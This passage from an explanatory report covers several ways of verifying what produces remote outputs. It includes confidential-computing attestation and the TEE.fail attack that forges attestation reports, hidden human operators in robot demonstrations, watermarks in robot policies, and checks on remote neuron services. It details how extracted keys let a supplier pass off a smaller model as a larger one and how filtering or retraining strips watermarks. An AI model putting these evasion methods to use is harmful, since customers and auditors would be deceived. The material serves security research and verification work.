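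Much of the remaining delay comes from the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test with vLLM, the CPU sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay, and handling more requests at once spreads it over more answers.

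When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs also have to encrypt the data they send one another. This reduces performance most when replies are short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt. For MiniMax on eight GPUs, performance fell by about 14% with replies of 256 tokens but only a few percent with replies of 2,048. Performance fell by 10% to 13% in training on eight GPUs, which involves constant exchanges.

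Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits from low figures, but they also published the unfavourable results. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

### Forged reports for less than $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack on that protection, described in *TEE.fail* (2026). They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing between them. When the same data is written to the same memory location, current server chips encrypt it identically each time, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. The team built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to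 the server and control of its operating system.

The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers that Intel's checks classed as trusted. They could then sign any report they liked for software running without protection on any processor. According to the Ritual employee's review, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

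The researchers then got past Nvidia's checks without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, and the applications they tested, including an interface to a language model, accepted it. Customers rely on the measured software to show that the CPU and GPU are in the same computer, and they can't rely on it if the CPU report is forged.

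A supplier with a stolen key could therefore put the hash of Llama's weights next to an answer from a much smaller model, and the customer's checks would pass. An attacker can also use a forged report to persuade a developer to send secret weights, or a customer to send private prompts, to an unprotected machine.

The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips, despite a feature meant to hide encrypted data from the operator. They did not report extracting the key the chips use to sign attestations.

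### The chip makers' responses and later checks

Intel and AMD both exclude attacks of this kind from what their products promise to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

A software update is unlikely to help. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. In a separate notice, Intel (2025) recommends a mode that checks the integrity of memory on newer chips, but it does so to protect against a related attack that tampers with memory addresses. Intel also advises customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected.

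A standard attestation report does not show where a machine is located. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers AI companies that run confidential virtual machines at a reputable cloud provider. Their customers cannot tell from the report whether the machine is in the provider's guarded data centre or in someone's basement.

Google now lets customers check whether an Intel server is one of its own. Each server has an identifier in the certificate that accompanies its reports. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look up this identifier in a public register of Google's machines, which also gives the machine's location. A second check ties the report to one particular virtual machine. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has added the register to its own verification program.

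This makes a stolen key much less useful, although it does not repair the encryption. Someone who extracts a key from their own server can forge reports only under that server's identity, which is not in Google's register. To pass the check, they would need a key from one of Google's machines.

The register covers only Google. Rezabek (2026) notes that such checks differ between cloud companies and do not cover customers who rent a whole physical server. Intel engineers have proposed a common format that any hosting company could use. Their July 2026 draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager signs it, rather than Intel. Intel's software makes these statements last five years by default, so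 one could still be valid after the server is sold. The draft therefore advises shorter periods. According to the Ritual employee's review, resetting the chip to its factory state also gives it a new identity and makes old statements useless.

### Who could cheat?

Attestation has advantages over the other methods. It can give evidence for every answer, which tests on outputs cannot, and it slows a well-configured server by only a few percent, far less than cryptographic proofs do. It also works with the floating-point models and random sampling that suppliers already use. With the ownership check, it can connect an answer to the weights that produced it, the type of chip they ran on and the company that holds the machine.

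But its strength depends on who has access to the server. If an AI company rents confidential machines from Google, it cannot attach a device to their memory without help from someone inside Google's data centre. Google would risk its reputation by helping and has little to gain from another company's cheaper model. A host that owns its servers has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires, and it keeps any savings from running a smaller model. Its reports still help to catch configuration mistakes and keep outside hackers away, but they are weak evidence that the host is honest. For the same reason, Imamura suggests that a neutral company should run the machines that audit secret weights.

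The customer also has to trust the chip maker, an assumption that Duddu and He list. A company that controls the keys at the top of the chain could certify a false report. The Ritual employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every chip they sell and that a government could demand those secrets, but calls this speculative.

Outsiders can't fully check the design either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, reports that Nvidia's proprietary components made the analysis harder. It calls the mode a major step forward but found that some information about messages between the CPU and GPU travels unencrypted. On the CPU side, according to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), researchers claim that a malicious cloud host can infer data from a confidential virtual machine by observing its use of shared parts of the processor. Intel replies that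 careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this. Such leaks threaten privacy more directly than they threaten the link between an answer and the weights that produced it.

Support also depends on the chip. Imamura's examples of suitable GPUs all come from Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Claude also runs on Amazon's and Google's chips, so a system built on Nvidia's reports would cover only some of its answers. To cover the rest, Anthropic would need equivalent evidence from Amazon and Google, and customers would need software that can check all three kinds.

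## Can an observer tell what controls a robot or a remote biological computer?

Someone watching a robot sees its movements, much as an API customer sees text. A model inside the robot, a model on a distant server or a person wearing a headset could all produce those movements, and people are bad at telling which. A watermark hidden in the motion can confirm that a particular model is in control, but a missing watermark leaves most other possibilities open. Services that give remote access to living neurons raise a similar problem, because software can produce the same kinds of signals.

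### From camera to motor

A robot's cameras and joint sensors send observations to a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions. The policy outputs commands, such as a target speed for each joint, and a faster program converts them into motor currents. As the robot moves, its cameras record new images and the cycle repeats.

Many recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction and return a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* that a company may offer such a policy through an API or as a sealed package that runs on site. (This is not the team that studied malicious gateways.) Chunks make remote control easier. If a robot performs 25 actions a second, a chunk of 25 gives it one second of movement, so a network delay of 100 milliseconds need not be visible.

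In teleoperation, a remote person controls the robot instead of a policy. The operator might wear a virtual reality headset that shows the robot's camera feed, while software translates their hand movements into commands. The motors respond to these commands just as they would to a policy's. A person and a policy can also share control. For example, the person might choose where the robot goes while software keeps it upright.

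Cutting the robot's network connection would narrow down what could be controlling it. If the robot keeps handling new tasks in a room that blocks radio signals, its controller is probably on board. If it stops, it may depend on a server or a person, or it may have a safety rule that halts it when it goes offline. Someone watching a demonstration or a video cannot run this test.

### Robots with people behind them

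Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event in October 2024 while people assisted them remotely. When a guest asked, one robot said a human was helping it, but that answer was only as reliable as whoever supplied the robot's voice. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, observers seem to have caught Optimus under remote control again at a tech expo in 2025.

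Remote operators frequently steer robots that appear autonomous on stage or in marketing videos, according to a summary of a February 23, 2026 MIT Technology Review investigation in DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026). Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a first-hand account, describes operators hidden behind the demonstration stage so that the robots would seem autonomous. At a robot race in the same building, spectators could see four engineers accompany one humanoid through an obstacle course. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control.

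The company 1X is open about using human operators for Neo, its $20,000 household robot. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes an "Expert Mode", in which people with headsets control the robot at times the owner schedules. The owner can list difficult tasks for them to do. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company's chief executive has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. The operators' sessions may also help train the robot's AI, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

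The ears of 1X's Neo robot light up blue when an operator has permission to take over, BGR reports. An owner can learn more from this light than from the robot's movements, but it indicates only permission, not whether a person or the model made a particular movement. The owner also has to trust 1X's system to switch the light on, and the chief executive concedes that security breaches are always possible. Monitoring the home network would not reveal who or what is in control, because a robot might send video to a human operator, to a model on a server or to a training dataset.

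SBS's *Hidden labor behind humanoid robots* (2026) points out that robots rely on human labour for training as well as for operation. A person who recorded training data last year isn't controlling the robot today, but the recordings can make the robot move like a person. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot policies, provides 1,800 demonstrations that operators recorded on real robots by moving a matching pair of arms by hand. A policy trained on them may copy the operators' hesitations and corrections, so humanlike movement is weak evidence of a human operator.

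### A person, a program or both?

*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) tested whether people could recognise a human controller from the timing of button presses. Pairs of volunteers performed a joint Simon task with an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, beside them. In a Simon task, players press a button in response to a feature such as colour and try to ignore its position on the screen. In the joint version, each partner responds to only one colour.

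In one condition, the other member of the pair controlled the robot's button presses from another room. In the other, a program controlled them. The program's reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed like a human's.

The volunteers recognised the human controller more often than chance, but they could not reliably tell when the program was in control. The program therefore passed this nonverbal version of the Turing test.

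A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Observers who guess "human" 60% of the time, whatever controls the robot, will be right in 60% of the human-controlled sessions even though they can't tell human control from any other kind.

The experiment is weak evidence about today's robots, because it reduced the robot's behaviour to when it pressed a button. An observer can also see how a household robot grips a cup, what it does after dropping one and how it handles an instruction its developers did not expect. These extra clues could reveal whether an operator or a policy controls the robot. But current policies learn whole movements from people, whereas the iCub program imitated only the range of human reaction times.

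In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) tried the opposite arrangement, in which a person spoke a chatbot's words. The person heard the words through an earpiece and repeated them aloud almost immediately, a technique called speech shadowing. The researchers called this combination of person and chatbot an echoborg.

In a Turing test, a chatbot was no more likely to pass when a person spoke its words (an "echoborg") than when it communicated by text, although the interrogators rated the echoborg as more human-like. In another study, participants had to decide whether the words came from a chatbot or from a person pretending to be one. Those who met an echoborg were more likely than those who used text to think a person was pretending. In a third study, participants were not told that a chatbot was involved, and the vast majority of those who spoke with an echoborg sensed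 nothing robotic, unlike those who used text.

The chatbots of 2015 were far easier to recognise than current language models, so the exact results would probably be different now, but the contrast between the studies is still useful. The human body did not help the chatbot pass as a person when people were looking for a machine, but nearly everyone who had no reason to look failed to notice the machine. Audiences at robot demonstrations may make the opposite mistake, since a metal body gives them little reason to suspect that a person is controlling it.

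### Testing policies on remote servers

Robotics researchers also test policies that they cannot inspect. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for comparing policies on a standard robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene of their choice, writes an instruction and receives the internet addresses of two servers without knowing which policy each one runs. The evaluator tries both policies from closely matched starting positions, scores each from 0 to 100 for progress and picks the better one. Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons among seven policies.

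A standard way to turn these preferences into a ranking, which RoboArena extends to allow for the difficulty of each task, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

Here θ_A and θ_B are the abilities of the two policies. If A's ability is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time. The formula assumes that each name stands for one policy throughout. Suppose a submitter's named policy wins 50% of its comparisons, and the submitter secretly replaces it in half of the sessions with one that wins 90%. The ranking would then treat the two as a single policy that wins 70% of the time.

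RoboArena expects submitters to host their own policies, so companies can take part without sharing their weights. The evaluators learn how well a server controls the arm, but not what runs on the server. Hiding the policies' names keeps the evaluators from favouring one, but does not prevent a submitter from changing the policy or letting a person control the arm. Using a person would be laborious, because they would have to be available whenever an evaluator started a session.

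RoboDojo also lets entrants use their own servers, but it sets stricter rules for a verified place on its leaderboard. The policy must control three types of robot and pass a check on object layouts that the entrant has not seen. The entrant must also release the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the code and the configuration. Results without a released checkpoint appear separately as unverified.

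Hidden layouts can expose a policy tuned by hand to the public ones. They can also expose a recorded sequence of movements, which fails when the objects are somewhere else. But a human operator or an undisclosed model could adapt to the new arrangement and pass.

Other researchers can test whether the released checkpoint reproduces the published scores. This works best in simulation, where a full evaluation has 2,100 episodes. If the success rate is about 50% and every episode counts equally, the standard error is about one percentage point. On real robots, each policy gets 10 trials per task, so at the same success rate the standard error for one task is about 16 points. A checkpoint that succeeds in four of the 10 trials may well be the same one that succeeded in six on the leaderboard.

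Even a close match shows only that the checkpoint can achieve the score, not that the entrant's server ran it during the test. The organisers could remove this doubt by running the checkpoint on their own computers.

### A watermark in the robot's movements

A developer who wants to recognise its policy on someone else's robot can hide a mark in the movements. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, introduced a method called Colored Noise Coherency, which an auditor can use without access to the robot. It relies on the random variation that many policies add to their actions:

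a_k = μ(o_k) + Σ(o_k) × ε_k

Here a_k is the action at step k, o_k is the observation, μ is the policy's preferred action, ε_k is random noise, and Σ sets the size of the noise. Normally, each noise value is independent of the one before. The watermark instead generates the noise from a secret key and concentrates it in a secret frequency band, such as 1.2 to 2.5 cycles per second. The noise keeps the same distribution at any single step, but over time it adds a faint rhythm that the key holder can reproduce.

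The auditor sees this rhythm only after the robot's weight and friction have altered it. To find it, the auditor regenerates the secret noise, stretches it to fit different possible policy speeds and compares it with the observed motion:

C(f) = S_WG(f) / √(S_WW(f) × S_GG(f))

This quantity is called coherency. S_WW and S_GG are the power of the watermark and of the observed motion at frequency f, and S_WG measures how the two vary together. The size of C runs from 0 to 1, like that of a correlation. A robot's body may weaken or delay the rhythm, but if it always does so in the same way, the size of C does not change.

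Other movements and camera noise do reduce it. If R is the power of the watermark divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then

|C|² = R / (R + 1)

|C| is about 0.71 when the mark and everything else are equally strong, and about 0.32 when everything else is nine times as strong as the mark. The detector averages |C| over the secret band, so it can find a mark too weak to notice by eye.

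Amir and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot that drove to random targets. They tracked it with motion-capture cameras for 50 seconds at a time, or about 1,000 decisions by the policy, and the method reliably separated marked from unmarked runs. The tests with ordinary video used rendered footage of simulated robots, including a two-legged runner, and gave near-perfect results. In most tasks, results improved little beyond about 1,000 decisions. A rival method based on fixed sine waves was about as easy to detect, but it also responded to the wrong keys, so it could not show whose policy was running.

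The cameras in these tests stayed still and had a full view of the robot. In a factory or a home, people and furniture would often block the view. The method also needs a policy that acts with some randomness, so it does not yet work for one that always takes its highest-ranked action.

A thief might try to remove the mark by filtering out the secret frequencies, but Amir and colleagues argue that this would spoil the robot's own movements. In a simulated example where 60% of the policy's signal overlapped with the secret band, a strong filter distorted the intended movements by 37.5%. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler mark by adding sine waves at 1 to 2 cycles per second to the robot's commands, then filtering out that band. The filter changed the commands only modestly, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection from a single run fell from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18%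 for another. They did not try the filter on Colored Noise Coherency. How much removing a mark disrupts a robot probably depends on how much its movements depend on frequencies in the filtered band.

### A watermark in the model's random numbers

Liu and colleagues' own watermark, from June 2026, avoids adding a visible rhythm to the commands. Many action models start each chunk with a list of random numbers, called a seed, and gradually turn it into a movement. The owner mixes some of these seeds with numbers generated from a secret key:

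z′ = √(1 − β²) × z + β × r

Here z is the ordinary seed, r is the list generated from the key, and β sets the strength of the mark. Since the squares of the two weights add up to 1, the mixed seed has the same bell-shaped distribution as an ordinary one. In the main tests, the owner marked up to five chunks per run and set β to 1, so r replaced z entirely in those chunks.

To check a suspect robot, the model's owner records the commands that reach the robot's motors. The owner then searches for a seed that would make the model produce those commands, and measures how closely the seed it finds matches r. It repeats the comparison with 32 wrong keys to see how close a match could arise by chance. The owner needs the model, the recorded commands and the observations the policy was responding to, so a video of the robot is not enough.

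The tests used two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, on simulated robots with one or two arms. π0.5 turns images directly into actions, while LingBot-VA first predicts how the scene will change. In the table, a separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rates are for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Model and robot | Separation after one run | Detected after 16 runs | Detected after 16 runs with attempts to disrupt the mark |
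|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 0.901 | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, two arms | 0.852 | 100% | 100% |

Extra runs matter most for π0.5. A separation of 0.852 means the average scores of marked and unmarked runs are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. This gap grows with the square root of the number of runs. By Liu and colleagues' formula, one run would detect the mark about 20% of the time, four runs about 74% and 16 runs almost always.

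The actual false-alarm rate was higher than planned in one case, at 2.4% after 16 runs for LingBot-VA with two arms. For π0.5 with one arm, strong smoothing or added jitter reduced detection of the mark to below 20% even after 64 runs, while the robot still did its tasks well.

Training a new model on the marked model's movements removed the mark. The separation between marked and unmarked models fell to 0.504 and 0.508, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues treat this attack as outside the watermark's purpose, because the thief has to pay for training and may end up with a worse model.

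### When the mark is missing

Finding a mark is good evidence that the marked policy produced the recorded movements, as long as the key has stayed secret. It doesn't show what controlled the robot outside the recording, and a short human intervention could go unnoticed even within it. In the tests of Colored Noise Coherency on the wheeled robot, the policy made about 20 decisions a second, so an operator who took over for five seconds would replace only about 100 of the 1,000 decisions in a typical recording.

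If the auditor finds no mark, a person may be steering the robot, or the robot may be running another developer's model. It may also be running the developer's marked policy after someone has filtered out the mark, or a model trained on that policy's movements. The recording may also be too short or too noisy for the auditor to detect the mark.

A test that never missed a mark would still rule out only policies that carry that mark. Suppose an auditor considers a marked policy, an unmarked model and a human operator equally likely. Finding no mark eliminates the marked policy and leaves the other two at 50% each. Testing more developers' keys would eliminate more models but would not show that a person was in control. Teleoperation software could add a mark to an operator's commands, but a company that wanted to hide its operators would leave it out.

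### Neurons or software?

Some companies, such as Cortical Labs, offer remote access to living neurons. The cells grow on electrodes, which stimulate them and record their electrical activity. Fischer, Hariri and Otte (2026) write in *CP2N2* that the wait for access to Cortical Labs' machine, the CL1, through the company's cloud service is about half a year.

Fischer and colleagues built a prototype for managing computers made from unusual materials and tested it without living tissue. A customer's program could use five systems in the same basic way through one interface: simulations of a chemical computer and of living neurons, two versions of a simulated electronic device, and Cortical Labs' official simulator.

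The prototype labels each system by what produced the results, from E0 for a mock interface to E5 for physical hardware or living tissue. Nothing in the tests ranked above E3, the official simulator. A customer's program cannot change the label, but the operator can set it in the configuration. The security design does not cover a compromised provider or false measurements from the equipment.

The tests show how much convincing detail software can supply. The simulated neurons' output includes a firing rate, response delay, noise, drift and a measure of the cells' health. In a run on Cortical Labs' simulator, the test program completed 14 trials, received 24 confirmations of stimulation and recorded 60 spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons produce. A separate program recalculated every result from the recording and got an exact match, even though the spikes came from a fixed test program.

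Limited availability is weak evidence of living tissue too. A culture of neurons can serve only one experiment at a time, but software can impose the same limit. When 32 clients competed for one simulated device, the prototype answered 87 of 96 requests with a busy message.

A customer could repeat the same stimulation and look for natural variation in the responses. Living cells vary from moment to moment and change with age and use, while a fixed program gives the same answer each time. But a dishonest provider could add random variation and slow drift to a program's output, or replay recordings from real neurons. Choosing new stimulation patterns at random would defeat a simple replay, because the responses have to fit the patterns, though it would not defeat a good simulation.

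These tests also require more access than the prototype allows. It returns a processed result but not the raw recordings. Customers choose from published experiments and, to protect the cells, cannot set the electrodes or the stimulation strength. A provider could offer a few unpredictable stimulation patterns within safe limits and release the raw recordings from those trials.

An inspector in the laboratory could get much stronger evidence. Researchers already record from neurons on electrodes to measure how chemicals affect their activity. The inspector could pick one of several cultures at random and add such a chemical without telling whoever runs the remote service when. If the customer then sees the expected change in that culture's recording at that time, the signals almost certainly come from that culture. To fake this, the provider would have to find out about the chemical and adjust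 a simulation in time.

The inspection covers only the session in which it takes place. A chip beside the electrodes could sign later recordings to show that they came from the same device, but the signature would not show that cells produced the signals. A signal generator connected to the electrodes could produce them instead, so the inspector would have to seal the device or return without warning.
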